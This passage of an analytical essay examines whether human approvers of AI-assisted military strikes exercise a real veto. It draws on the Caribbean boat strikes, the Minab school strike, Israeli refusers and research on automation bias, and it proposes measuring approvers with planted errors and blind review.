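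A target's junior rank is a weak legal reason to check less carefully. What counts as "feasible" depends partly on military considerations, so the officer who told Abraham that a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time was making a legal argument of a sort. But the check protects people whom the software has wrongly marked, and the low value of a real militant is no reason to take less care about killing someone who isn't one.

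### Survivors in the water

Even the clearest examples of an unlawful order can become contested. On 2 September 2025 American forces killed eleven people in an attack on a boat in the Caribbean that the government said was carrying drugs. The attack began a long campaign. News organisations reported that a second strike killed survivors clinging to the wreckage, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) notes in a related case.

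The Pentagon's law of war manual uses an order to fire on shipwrecked people as its example of a clearly illegal order. The precedent dates from 1921, when a German court convicted two submarine officers who had helped their commander fire on the lifeboats of a hospital ship, the *Llandovery Castle*. The court held that they must have known such an order was unlawful.

The Trump administration said that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels and that the boat was a lawful target. The White House said Admiral Frank Bradley, who commanded the operation, had acted within his authority and the law in ordering the second strike to make sure the boat was destroyed. The Washington Post reported that Hegseth had given a spoken order to kill everyone on board. Hegseth denied this, and members of Congress said Bradley had told them he received no such order.

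Critics made two objections. Many lawyers said there was no armed conflict, which would make every strike in the campaign an unlawful killing. Others added that even in a war, the survivors were shipwrecked, so nobody could lawfully attack them. These objections would put a junior officer in quite different positions. The first depends on a disputed question of international law, and the Justice Department had advised that the campaign was lawful, so a court might well not find the illegality manifest. The second depends on what the two survivors were doing in the water.

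Legislators who watched the video disagreed about that too. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, said the men were trying to right a boat loaded with drugs and stay in the fight. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, saw two people in clear distress with no means of getting away. The law protects shipwrecked people only if they refrain from hostile acts, so the legality of the strike depends partly on which reading is right. Cotton's is unconvincing, because trying to stay afloat on a capsized hull isn't an attack on anybody. About 40 minutes had passed since the first strike, so there was time to look carefully and ask a lawyer. No charges over the strike are publicly known.

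### "You can refuse illegal orders"

On 18 November 2025, before the reports about the survivors became a national controversy, six Democratic members of Congress released a video addressed to the armed forces and intelligence services. All six had served in one or the other. Senator Mark Kelly, a retired navy captain, told viewers, "You can refuse illegal orders." The video also said they "must" refuse them, which describes a duty rather than a right. It did not explain that the duty applies only when the illegality is known or obvious, and it named no particular order. Critics complained that it left troops to work out a difficult area of law for themselves, at their own risk.

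President Trump called the video "seditious behavior, punishable by death". Hegseth censured Kelly in January 2026 and began proceedings that could reduce his retirement rank and pay. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the censure covered statements Kelly had made since June 2025. Hegseth found that these statements had described lawful operations as illegal and counselled troops to refuse related orders. Before the censure, Kelly had told CNN that a second strike to kill survivors "seems to" be a war crime, and that he would have refused to carry it out.

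Neither side disputed the underlying rule. Hegseth had said in 2016 that the military would not follow unlawful orders from a president. They disagreed about who may tell soldiers that a current operation might be illegal. Kelly's lawyers argued that punishing him violated his right to free speech. The government replied that the armed forces depend on obedience, that the limits on soldiers' speech still apply to a retired officer, and that Kelly should use the military's own appeals process before going to court.

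In February, a grand jury refused prosecutors' request to indict the six legislators. Two days later, Judge Richard Leon blocked Kelly's punishment while the case continues. He held that no court had ever extended the limits on serving members' speech to retired members, and he declined to do so. OPB's *Pentagon appeals order blocking Sen. Mark Kelly’s punishment* (2026) reports that the government appealed later that month and that Hegseth answered the ruling with "Sedition is sedition". At a hearing on 7 May, the latest step reported, two of the three appeal judges seemed inclined to side with Kelly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight*.

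Leon protected a retired officer's freedom to talk about refusing unlawful orders. He did not have to decide whether any order was unlawful or what a soldier should do about one. An approver still in uniform has less freedom to say the same thing in public, and the ruling does not protect her if she refuses an order that a military judge later finds lawful.

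## What refusal costs the person who refuses

An approver who refuses lawfully can still harm her career. Even if a court finds that her refusal was not a crime, it cannot make her commander promote her or keep her in the targeting cell. She may also know, before she decides, that signing is safer for her than refusing.

### Four outcomes

| The approver | Who learns of it, and when | What usually follows for her |
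|---|---|---|
| Approves a right target | The commander, at once | Credit for getting through the list, or nothing |
| Approves a wrong target | Perhaps nobody, or investigators and journalists months later | Usually little, because many people took part, but occasionally severe blame |
| Refuses a right target | The commander, at once, and many others if the target later attacks | Questions, then personal blame if people die |
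| Refuses a wrong target | The commander, at once, though he may never learn that she was right | Questions, and seldom any credit |

When an officer refuses to approve a strike her commander wants, he can't tell at the time whether she is right. If she is, the targeted man goes on with his life and nobody learns how close he came to dying. But her name is on the refusal if she is wrong and the man fires a rocket the next week, as he may.

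A wrong approval comes to light slowly and implicates many people. Nine months after the Minab strike, the public still did not know who had approved it. Fox News' *Did a military lawyer witness the Venezuela 'double tap' boat strike?* quotes a claim that "literally hundreds" of staff, dozens of them lawyers, watched the September 2025 attack in which survivors of the first strike were killed. Admiral Bradley also consulted his command's top lawyer before ordering the second strike, according to The Intercept's *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* (2025). Maurer (2026), in *How to Choose Which Military Members to Hold Accountable*, discusses how hard it would be to decide whom to prosecute for the boat strikes. In an earlier passage, quoted in Global Military Justice Reform's *The Caribbean boat strikes* (2025), he considered prosecution viable only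 if President Trump left office without pardoning those involved and a later administration pursued them.

Commanders have some reason to doubt a refusal. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode an AI's advice in 30.5 percent of trials, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. But participants were still more likely to override wrong advice than correct advice. In one condition, they rejected 44 percent of the wrong recommendations and 32 percent of the correct ones. A refusal that reliable is a good reason to check the file again, but it doesn't prove that the file is wrong.

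A simple calculation shows what these incentives could do to an approver who cared only about her career. Let *p* be the chance that the target is wrong, *q* the chance that a wrong approval is discovered and blamed on her, *C* the cost to her of that blame, and *r* the cost of refusing. She gains by refusing only if

*p* × *q* × *C* > *r*

Suppose she would lose 100 points if blamed and 1 point for refusing, and *q* is 2 percent. She will then approve any target she thinks is less than 50 percent likely to be wrong. Her threshold falls to 5 percent if the army makes discovery and blame ten times more likely, or cuts the penalty for refusing to a tenth of a point. Most people also care about not killing a stranger, so real approvers should do better, but the incentives push them towards signing.

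### Punishment with and without a charge

The formal risk is prosecution. Under American military law, wilfully disobeying a superior officer can bring up to five years' confinement in peacetime and, in theory, death in wartime. Courts presume the order was lawful. The threat applies mainly to an approver whose superior has ordered her to approve, not to one who rejects a recommendation.

Informal risks apply to every refusal. A commander can reassign the person who refuses, write her a lukewarm performance report, or give the next list of targets to somebody else. He needs no charge or hearing to do this, and he may have an innocent reason, which makes retaliation hard to prove.

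### Israeli refusers

The closest documented case to an approver's refusal dates from January 2003. After two suicide bombings killed 23 people in Tel Aviv, the Israeli government told the army to list targets for retaliation. An intelligence lieutenant held back information about one of them, a building in the West Bank, until it was too late to strike. Colleagues said he had become suspicious when asked how many people were likely to be inside at the time of the attack. According to Israel National News, he told officials that he wanted to "prevent injury to innocent Palestinians", and he lost his post but kept his rank. Other press accounts describe a court-martial.

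In a larger protest in September 2014, 43 intelligence reservists from Unit 8200 wrote to the prime minister refusing to take part in actions against Palestinians. The army dismissed signatories in January 2015, but reports differ on how many. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF dismisses unit 8200 reservists who refused to serve in Palestinian territories* gives the number as 43, while Zitun, in *IDF dismisses several intel reservists over refusenik letter*, reports that the army dismissed only some of them and had called up few of the signatories in recent years. More than 200 veterans of the unit also published a reply saying they were "ashamed" of the signatories, according to The Forward.

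Refusing quietly had been much easier. One reservist told Haaretz that anyone in the unit could easily avoid reserve duty, and Ynet's *Intel troops* reports that some signatories had already been doing so under various pretexts. The army could overlook such absences, but it learned nothing from them about what troubled its analysts.

In 2025 the army punished people who had not refused anything. Nearly 1,000 retired and reserve members of the air force signed a letter in April calling for the return of the hostages in Gaza, even if that meant ending the war. Zitun and Ganot report in *Air Force reservists who signed letter against continuing war to be removed* that about a tenth of the signatories were active reservists, and that one signatory said the letter was not a call to refuse. The army said it would remove the active reservists. It had warned them beforehand to withdraw their names,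 and All Israel News found that at least five had done so before the letter was published.

In a statement quoted by KION, the army reasoned that someone who works a shift in an air force control room cannot later "express a lack of confidence in the mission", which bears directly on approvers. But the threat of dismissal did not stop the protest from spreading. *Thousands of Israeli reservists & veterans back Air Force letter* (Dayan, Kubovich and Peleg, 2025) reports that thousands of people signed further petitions after the dismissals.

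In June 2025, 41 intelligence officers and reservists refused to support operations in Gaza, calling the orders "clearly illegal", according to Polskie Radio's *Israeli intelligence officers refuse Gaza duty, call war ‘illegal’* (2025). They did not give their names, so outsiders cannot trace what happened to them.

Most of the known penalties in these cases were the loss of a role. That is a modest loss for a reservist with a civilian career, but it could end a professional officer's livelihood. Except for the lieutenant, these people were objecting to a war or an occupation rather than to a particular file, so their treatment is only a rough guide to what happens to someone who rejects one name on a list.

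### American officers who left

The most prominent American case is Admiral Alvin Holsey, who led Southern Command, the headquarters responsible for the boat strikes in the Caribbean. Hegseth announced in October 2025 that Holsey would step down, less than a year into the job. Holsey retired in December from what is usually a three-year post and gave no reason, according to Newser's *Commander Retires Without Addressing Boat Strikes* (2025).

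The reported reasons for Admiral Holsey's departure come from unnamed sources. Mediaite's *Hegseth Reportedly Ousted Admiral Who Expressed Concerns About Legality of Boat Bombings* summarises a Wall Street Journal report in which two Pentagon officials said that Hegseth had asked Holsey to leave after months of discord, and that Holsey had raised concerns about whether the strikes were legal. Sources told CNN (2025) that Hegseth thought Holsey was not moving aggressively enough against drug traffickers. The Independent reports that the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, had earlier denied any "hesitation or concerns about this mission". The two anonymous accounts are compatible, since a commander who doubts that an operation is lawful may well move slowly, and his superior can then remove him for that.

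Unnamed sources also told NBC that Southern Command's top lawyer, Colonel Paul Meagher, had objected in August 2025, before the first strike. If so, his superiors overruled him. Nearly 11 months after the strikes began, Walsh (2026) counted 221 deaths in the strike videos that American officials had posted.

*Military lawyer swiftly fired after defying Trump deportation push* (Goodman, 2025) reports that Christopher Day, an Army Reserve lawyer serving as a temporary immigration judge, was fired around 2 December 2025. He had allowed the migrant to stay in six of the 11 cases he concluded that November. The Justice Department would not discuss why he was fired. The timing suggests that his rulings may have been the cause. Even if they were not, other temporary judges could conclude that ruling for migrants might put their jobs at risk.

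Officers can leave early for reasons other than refusal. Brigadier General Eric Widmar, legal adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, retired nearly a year early in 2026, and some coverage grouped him with the officers Hegseth had removed. But he told Rutledge that he was leaving for family reasons after two years of living apart from his wife (*Senior Military Adviser to Joint Chiefs Is Retiring Earlier Than Expected*, 2026).

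An essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that nobody in the current administration will prosecute an officer for obeying Hegseth, while objectors like Holsey are "shown the Pentagon door". The claim about Holsey is less certain than the essay suggests, but an ambitious officer might still conclude that objecting is riskier than obeying.

### The moral crumple zone

Blame for a wrong approval is usually spread across many people, but after a notorious failure it can fall on one. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the person nearest to it can absorb the blame and so protect the technology's reputation, despite having had limited control over the system.

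One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which was full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, though the operators had acted on the information the plant's designers had given them.

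In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had misclassified her, and the car's built-in emergency braking was switched off while Uber's software was driving. Public attention soon shifted to the safety driver, who had been looking down. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. Prosecutors did not criminally charge Uber.

Elish accepts that these people did make mistakes, so the idea does not excuse them. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians had no way to see the fault. Investigators had traced it to the software by the time the accidents became widely known, and the manufacturer took the blame.

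By that reasoning, an approver is most likely to be blamed when a strike quickly becomes a scandal and something on her screen could have warned her. Giving her better evidence therefore makes her a better check on the system, but also easier to blame. Blaming her is fair if she had time to read the evidence and could refuse without losing her job. Otherwise, her approval mainly helps the commander who set the pace and the company that built the software avoid blame.

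### Does liability make people careful?

Making approvers answer for their decisions can make them check more, as it did for Skitka's volunteers. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a test in which 52 students identified combatants using an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors, but holding them accountable removed the difference.

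Mosier, Skitka and colleagues told some airline pilots that they would have to account for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, were more likely to check the automation and made fewer errors. The researchers made this comparison after the experiment, so it may only show that conscientious pilots tend both to feel accountable and to check the automation. The results still suggest that an extra threat of being held accountable adds little for people who already take the job seriously.

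Rewards can also make people more willing to disagree with a machine. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes five experiments in which the advice was usually wrong. When participants earned money for accuracy, they relied on the AI less, overrode it more and gave more correct answers. But they still said "I don't know" far less often than people without AI. An approver who says "I don't know" sends the file back, which is often the right decision.

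Psychologists have found that people who must justify a decision to someone whose preference they know tend to move towards that preference, unless they are strongly motivated to be accurate. An approver who answers only to a commander in a hurry may therefore defer more to the system as her accountability increases. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, suggest that managers may also follow an algorithm because they expect their audience to see it as objective. They note, however, that closer scrutiny could draw attention to the algorithm's errors and reduce reliance on it.

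Following a machine's advice does seem to shift some responsibility away from the person who takes it. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), observers held AI advisers nearly as responsible as human advisers when someone followed their selfish advice, with average scores of 35.7 and 37.8. The study did not involve killing, and observers may be less forgiving when someone has died.

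No experiment seems to have varied the liability of people who approve real strikes. On the available evidence, liability helps when an independent reviewer asks what the approver checked, after approvals as well as refusals. If only refusals require a written explanation, the easiest way to avoid writing one is to approve.

### Protections on offer

A US whistleblower law forbids reprisals against service members who report suspected violations to Congress, an inspector general or their chain of command. It protects only the report, so an officer who refuses an order and is wrong about its legality can still face charges. Reprisal investigations are also slow enough that an officer can lose a promotion before one ends. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon's inspector general took an average of 526 days to complete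 them, against a target of 180.

Outside legal advice is faster. The National Institute of Military Justice (2026), a private organisation, runs the Orders Project, which connects service members with lawyers experienced in military justice. This could help an officer who expects to face a doubtful policy for months, but it is of little use to someone who has three minutes to decide and a classified file the lawyer may not be allowed to see. No published figures show whether people who sought such advice fared better.

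Conscientious objection gives more immediate relief. Lonsdorf and Bowman (2026) report in *There's growing disquiet in the military. The Iran war made it worse* that American applicants must leave the duties they object to as soon as they apply. A decision can still take months or years, and the process involves a psychological evaluation and interviews with a chaplain and an investigating officer. One counselling centre took on more than 80 clients in March 2026, almost twice its usual number for a year, and a counsellor said nearly all callers mentioned the Minab school.

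Applicants for conscientious objector status must object to "war in any form" (The Intercept, 2026), so an analyst who would approve most strikes but refuse a particular one does not qualify. Israel's High Court similarly ruled in 2002 that the law does not protect selective refusal. Conscientious objection protects those who refuse, but it also removes the people most likely to veto a strike, and their replacements may be more willing to approve strikes.

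Anonymity helps only if it hides the refuser from the person who can punish her. The 2014 signatories' names never appeared in public, but the army knew whom to dismiss. An army could assign each file to a random approver from a pool and show the commander only the decisions, while an inspector kept the names for later investigation. That would work in a large headquarters, but in a small cell the commander would soon guess who had refused.

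If approvers could refuse a strike without giving reasons, as an airline pilot can call off a landing, they wouldn't have to argue with a superior. No army is publicly known to give them this right. The drawback is that an unexplained refusal doesn't help anyone correct the file and could conceal laziness or prejudice. A short factual note, such as "image older than the building's fence", would preserve most of the benefit, as long as the approver doesn't have to persuade the commander before the refusal takes effect.

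### Discipline

Military leaders object that an army cannot function if its members choose which orders to follow. Carrie Lee, a former professor at the US Army War College, told The War Horse that the rules on unlawful orders do not cover what a service member personally considers immoral. The Israeli army responded to the 2014 letter by saying that soldiers with moral doubts must take them to their commanders. The lieutenant's case supports the objection, because he privately decided what his superiors would know about a target, and another officer could use the same method to conceal evidence that a target was civilian.

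This argument is strong against secret obstruction and against refusing lawful duties for political reasons, but much weaker against an approver who openly rejects a file, since the army gave her the job of judging it. *When Military Leaders Fear Speaking Up, Everyone Is at Risk* (Baumgartner, Chamberlin and colleagues, 2026) argues that leaders need to be able to challenge questionable orders without fear of retaliation. A commander who punishes objections will also hear fewer of them, including those that would have saved him from a mistake.

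Urgency is a better reason to limit refusals. If an enemy rocket crew is about to fire, a ten-minute dispute may get people on the approver's own side killed. An army could let a commander override her in such cases if he signs for the strike himself and an officer outside his command reviews it within days. He would then be personally answerable for the override, and her refusal would stay on the record.

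## How to tell a real veto from a nominal one

To judge whether its approvers refuse the strikes they should, an army needs to know how many recommendations were wrong and how many of those the approvers refused. A record of refusals alone shows only how often they say no.

### What a refusal rate leaves out

Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *d* the approver's detection rate and *f* the false refusal rate. Then

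share refused = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Suppose 10 percent of recommendations are wrong, and an approver refuses 90 percent of the wrong ones and 2 percent of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 recommendations, she refuses 90 wrong ones and 18 correct ones, or 10.8 percent of the total. A colleague faces the same error rate but refuses only 1 percent, or ten recommendations. Even if all ten are wrong, he catches only a tenth of the 100 errors. The share of errors an approver catches can't exceed the refusal rate divided by the error rate.

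Without the error rate, a refusal rate means almost nothing. Each of these four approvers refuses 20 recommendations out of 1,000, the same 2 percent as Utah's judges:

| Wrong recommendations (*e*) | Detection rate (*d*) | False refusal rate (*f*) | Wrong recommendations approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 20% | 0% | 80 |
| 10% | 11% | 1% | 89 |
| 10% | 2% | 2% | 98 |

The approver in the bottom row does no better than someone refusing at random. A high refusal rate alone would not change this, because a veto improves on chance only when *d* is larger than *f*.

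To estimate *e*, an army could take a random sample of recommendations before any approver sees them and have a separate team spend hours checking each one against fresh sources. The Israeli army did a rough version of this when its staff checked several hundred Lavender names and found a tenth wrong. An army would have to repeat the check whenever officers lowered the cut-off, because the refusal rate alone would not reveal a rise in *e*. If *e* rises from 5 to 20 percent while the refusal rate stays at 5 percent, approvers are missing at least three-quarters of the errors.

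Neither the error rate nor the refusal rate is public for American strikes in Iran. Air Force Times cites old Pentagon figures on object recognition, but they can't substitute for the error rate, because the software may mislabel a truck that never becomes a target or correctly label a building that is in fact a school.

### Planted threats at the airport

The direct way to measure *d* is to plant wrong recommendations and count how many the approver refuses. Airports have tested baggage screeners this way since the 1990s. Their X-ray machines use *threat image projection*, software that occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. When a screener spots the image and presses a button, the software displays a message that the threat was not real. It also displays a message if the screener misses the image and lets the bag through, and it records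 both hits and misses.

Governments mostly keep the detection rates secret, but researchers have published findings on when the method works. In *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005), Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger concluded that testers need to pool many results and use a large, varied library of threats. They also recommended allowing for difficulty, since some objects are harder to see from certain angles or in a cluttered bag. With Olive Wetter, they then used projected threats to evaluate computer-based training as a remedy. *Adaptive Computer-Based Training Increases on the Job Performance of X-Ray Screeners* (2007) reports that screeners who received the training found more projected threats at work, including types they had not trained on.

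Estimating an approver's detection rate precisely takes many planted errors. If she catches 18 of 20, her true rate could plausibly be from 70 to 97 percent. If she catches 180 of 200, the range narrows to 85 to 93 percent. Someone who reviews 90 files a day, one in a hundred of them planted, would need about 220 working days to see 200 planted errors. A cell of 20 people would see that many in 11 days, so an army could estimate a cell's detection rate much sooner than an individual's.

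Projected pictures test only one step of the search. In 2006 undercover testers tried to carry fake bombs and bomb parts through American checkpoints. According to a classified report that USA Today obtained in 2007, screeners missed about 75 percent of them in Los Angeles, 60 percent in Chicago and 20 percent in San Francisco. San Francisco's screeners faced constant covert tests, which may be why they did better, but they also worked for a private company instead of the government.

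Planting errors may also help reviewers catch real ones, because people miss fewer problems when problems are more common. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to keep volunteers alert to rare targets. Most failed, but a short burst of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback worked, and the benefit lasted when targets became rare again.

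But feedback doesn't always teach people much. For *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Grant Ho and colleagues sent ten rounds of fake scam emails to more than 19,500 employees of a California hospital system over eight months. Employees who received training fell for the emails only 1.7 percent less often than those who received none. Similarly, an army could plant errors for years and measure precisely how often its approvers missed them, without the approvers getting any better at catching them.

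### How to plant a false target

Unlike a projected gun, a planted target could hurt someone if the approval reached a weapon. The safest test is therefore a replay, in which approvers work through old files, some containing known mistakes, on a system with no connection to firing units. Its weakness is that everyone involved knows that nothing is at stake.

No army is publicly known to plant errors among live targets as a test. If one did, a test team outside the command could invent a person or building, without using anyone's real name or home, and give it coordinates on an empty firing range. Firing units would accept an approved file only if it carried a release code, which the test team would issue for genuine files and never for planted ones. A software failure would then delay a real strike, whereas the failure of a filter designed to remove planted files would let a false strike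 go ahead.

The screen would reveal the test as soon as the approver decided, and staff would then delete the file from every database it had reached. A forgotten test entry could be as dangerous in ten years as the old entry for Minab was. Commanders would also need to suspend the tests whenever troops were under attack.

Testing approvers with files that contain planted mistakes could do harm if an approver passes a doubtful file, assuming it is probably a test. To discourage this, the army would have to count every approved test file as a serious failure. The planted mistakes also have to resemble real ones. If every test file contains a visible contradiction, the test measures only how well people spot visible errors. Testers should copy mistakes from past investigations, in roughly the proportions in which they occurred, and give credit to an approver who asks for more evidence when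 nothing in the file reveals the mistake.

Testing the software alone can't show whether a veto is real. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that existing tests of AI models reveal little about how people use the models when they are stressed, short of time and working within a hierarchy. A useful test would take place on a night shift, with the usual workload and a commander waiting for the answer.

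### Judging first and giving reasons

If approvers catch too few errors, an army can change the screen or the procedure. For example, it can have the approver record her judgement before she sees the machine's answer. She then can't simply adopt that answer, and any disagreement is on record.

The luggage experiment supports this, and so does a test closer to police work. In *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process* (2024), Ujué Agudo and colleagues asked volunteers to decide whether defendants were guilty. Wrong advice from an AI system reduced their accuracy more when they saw it before making up their own minds.

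Newer evidence is less clear. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 70 clinicians diagnosed written cases. Those who saw the AI's opinion first were right 85 percent of the time, and those who gave their own first were right 82 percent of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Accuracy was 75 percent with ordinary reference tools and 90 percent for the AI alone. Because the AI was right so often, overall accuracy is a poor measure of how people handle its mistakes. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues found that veterinary radiologists who committed to a judgment before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. Judging first may therefore raise *f* along with *d*.

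The main drawback is the time the approver needs to read the file. In a targeting centre, the approver also knows that the machine recommended everyone in the queue, even if the score is hidden. The test team could mix in files on people the machine had not flagged, with the same safeguards as for planted targets, much as police put innocent people in a lineup.

Requiring a written reason is another way to make the approver look at the evidence, but it can backfire if only one answer needs a reason. For *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check an AI system's suggestions. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged put in less effort and accepted more wrong suggestions.

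The form should therefore require as much work to approve a strike as to reject it, and ask for a specific reason, such as which source identifies this man and when it dates from. Writing reasons for 90 files takes 45 minutes at 30 seconds each. People soon learn to paste a stock phrase, and a language model can now write a plausible reason for any decision, so inspectors would have to check some of the reasons against the files.

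### A second reviewer who doesn't know the first answer

A second reviewer catches more if she doesn't know what the first one decided. Fingerprint examiners are a good test case because researchers can give them pairs of prints whose true source is known. In *Accuracy and Reliability of Forensic Latent Fingerprint Decisions* (2011), Bradford Ulery and colleagues tested 169 examiners, five of whom declared false matches. The researchers compared different examiners' independent answers on the same pairs and found that a second opinion would have exposed every false match and most of the missed matches.

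Reviewers who know the first examiner's conclusion can repeat his mistake, as the FBI learned in 2004. One of its examiners matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, and colleagues who knew his conclusion verified the match. The FBI held Mayfield for two weeks before Spanish police traced the print to someone else.

Blind review roughly doubles the labour, so an army could reserve it for doubtful files and a random sample of the rest. Blind reviewers still need a fresh source of information.

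### Dates, caps and clocks

No published experiment seems to have tested whether showing the date of each source helps people who approve strikes. Researchers could easily test this by planting the same outdated file with and without the dates and comparing how often approvers refuse it. The risk of showing dates is that a recent one reassures people about a source that is wrong for some other reason.

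Caps on approvals per hour are meant to keep reviewers attentive. Congress ordered similar limits for the technicians who look for cancer cells in cervical smears, after press reports in 1987 that overworked laboratory staff had missed cancers. A technician in the United States may now examine no more than 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours. European rules normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray images, then require at least ten minutes away from them. In *When and Why Threats Go Undetected* (2016), Renata Meuter and Philippe Lacherez found that when bags were arriving quickly, screeners at an Australian airport became worse at detecting fake threats projected into the X-ray images as their shift went on.

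A cap means either fewer strikes or more staff. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that armies deploy targeting systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. A cap would work against that purpose, so a commander who wants more targets will resist it or grant himself exceptions.

A minimum time per decision is a weaker version of the same idea. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would set a legal minimum of five seconds to prevent rubber-stamping. Five seconds may be all that a missile defence crew has, but it is far too short for a planned target. It would permit 720 approvals an hour, and B.'s 20-second checks in Gaza would have met it easily. *Ahead of NDAA Markup, NatSec and AI Leaders Call for Human Oversight*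 reports that in June the group's president and others signed a letter asking Congress that approvers have enough time and information for genuine judgement. That is a better standard, though a vague one. Planted errors could make it exact if reviews were lengthened until approvers stopped catching more of them.

An army also has to decide whether silence counts as refusal or consent when an operator doesn't respond in time. Heath Ruff and colleagues compared similar arrangements in *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity* (2002), in which 12 people each supervised up to four simulated drones. The researchers deliberately gave some of them wrong suggestions. A system that waited for consent had clear performance advantages over both manual control and a system that acted unless the operator objected. The sample was small, but few other experiments bear so directly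 on the question.

Urgent defence would need a separate rule. An army should also record requests that expire unanswered separately from refusals, because otherwise a cell that ignores half its queue will appear to have a very strict approver.

### Prompts that argue back

Software can also prompt users to question its recommendations. Jovchevski and colleagues propose two tools for this, *reflection machines* and *defeaters*. Both add "epistemic friction", the paper's term for making the user stop and think before accepting an answer. For Minab, a prompt might have read: "The newest image on file is several years old. What would show that this is still a military building?"

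Tests of similar ideas are moderately encouraging. Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues, in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making Through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), found that having a language model argue against an AI system's recommendation could help groups rely on the system more appropriately, without much extra work. In the fact-checking experiment with online workers, a model that argued both sides reduced over-reliance on its answers, but did no better than giving people the sources. Zana Buçinca and colleagues, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), found that features that forced people to think reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most, so an army that chose its software by user ratings might discard the best designs.

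If a prompt objects to every recommendation, people soon start dismissing it automatically. When 900 of 1,000 recommendations are correct and the software challenges them all, nine in ten of its objections are pointless. The software should object only when it has found something specific. An objection also can't include facts that the system doesn't have.

### What changed after Minab

The American military has added more machine checking. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, says that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Staff use more public information about civilian activity and follow stricter procedures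 for updating planned targets before a strike.

These changes address what went wrong at Minab more directly than another signature would have. But Pentagon officials told Bloomberg that Maven still can't correct the official intelligence databases. Unless a person fixes the entry, the same mistake can come back in the next plan.

A second machine check can help or hinder an approver, depending on how carefully she examines the targets it doesn't flag. Suppose 100 of 1,000 targets are wrong and an approver working without the check catches 50. The new check flags 40 of the errors, and she refuses 36 of those. If she examines the unflagged targets as carefully as before, she catches 30 of the remaining 60 errors, for a total of 66. If she takes the lack of a flag as clearance and catches only 12 of them, the total is 48, slightly worse than without the check.

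Something like this happened in breast cancer screening. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (2015), by Constance Lehman and colleagues, studied software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms. Radiologists who read some mammograms with the software and some without found 83 percent of cancers with it and 90 percent without it. This is a reason to measure the approver and the check together, with planted errors that the check misses as well as ones it flags. It is not a reason to reject machine checks, because modern software is much better and has had better results in trials.

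A veto is also more likely to be real if the display shows what the system checked and what it didn't. "No anomalies found" encourages the approver to trust the result, while "compared with an image from 3 February; no check of who uses the building" shows the approver what still needs checking. The second kind of display could have corrected the staff who expected Maven to flag stale intelligence at Minab.

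Better flags won't help if commanders ignore them, as CNN's sources said they did before the strike. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, argue that the American and Israeli systems meet the requirement for human approval on paper, while incentives, automation bias and resistance to accountability undermine it. They are too confident that Claude picked out the school; that is still disputed, but their argument doesn't depend on it. A flag would be harder to ignore if it blocked a strike until someone resolved it with new evidence and signed for it.

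*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary for Foreign Policy In Focus, points out that no American rule requires a halt, an independent audit and a public account after grave harm to civilians. Pausing every operation could endanger troops, but a narrower rule could suspend strikes on one type of target, such as buildings with no recent image. The same rule could also apply before anyone dies, when a cell's score on planted errors falls too low.

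In October, the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision at Minab, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). He is probably right, since American procedure calls for a human to make it. But a human would have made the final decision whether the veto was real or nominal.

### The September hearing

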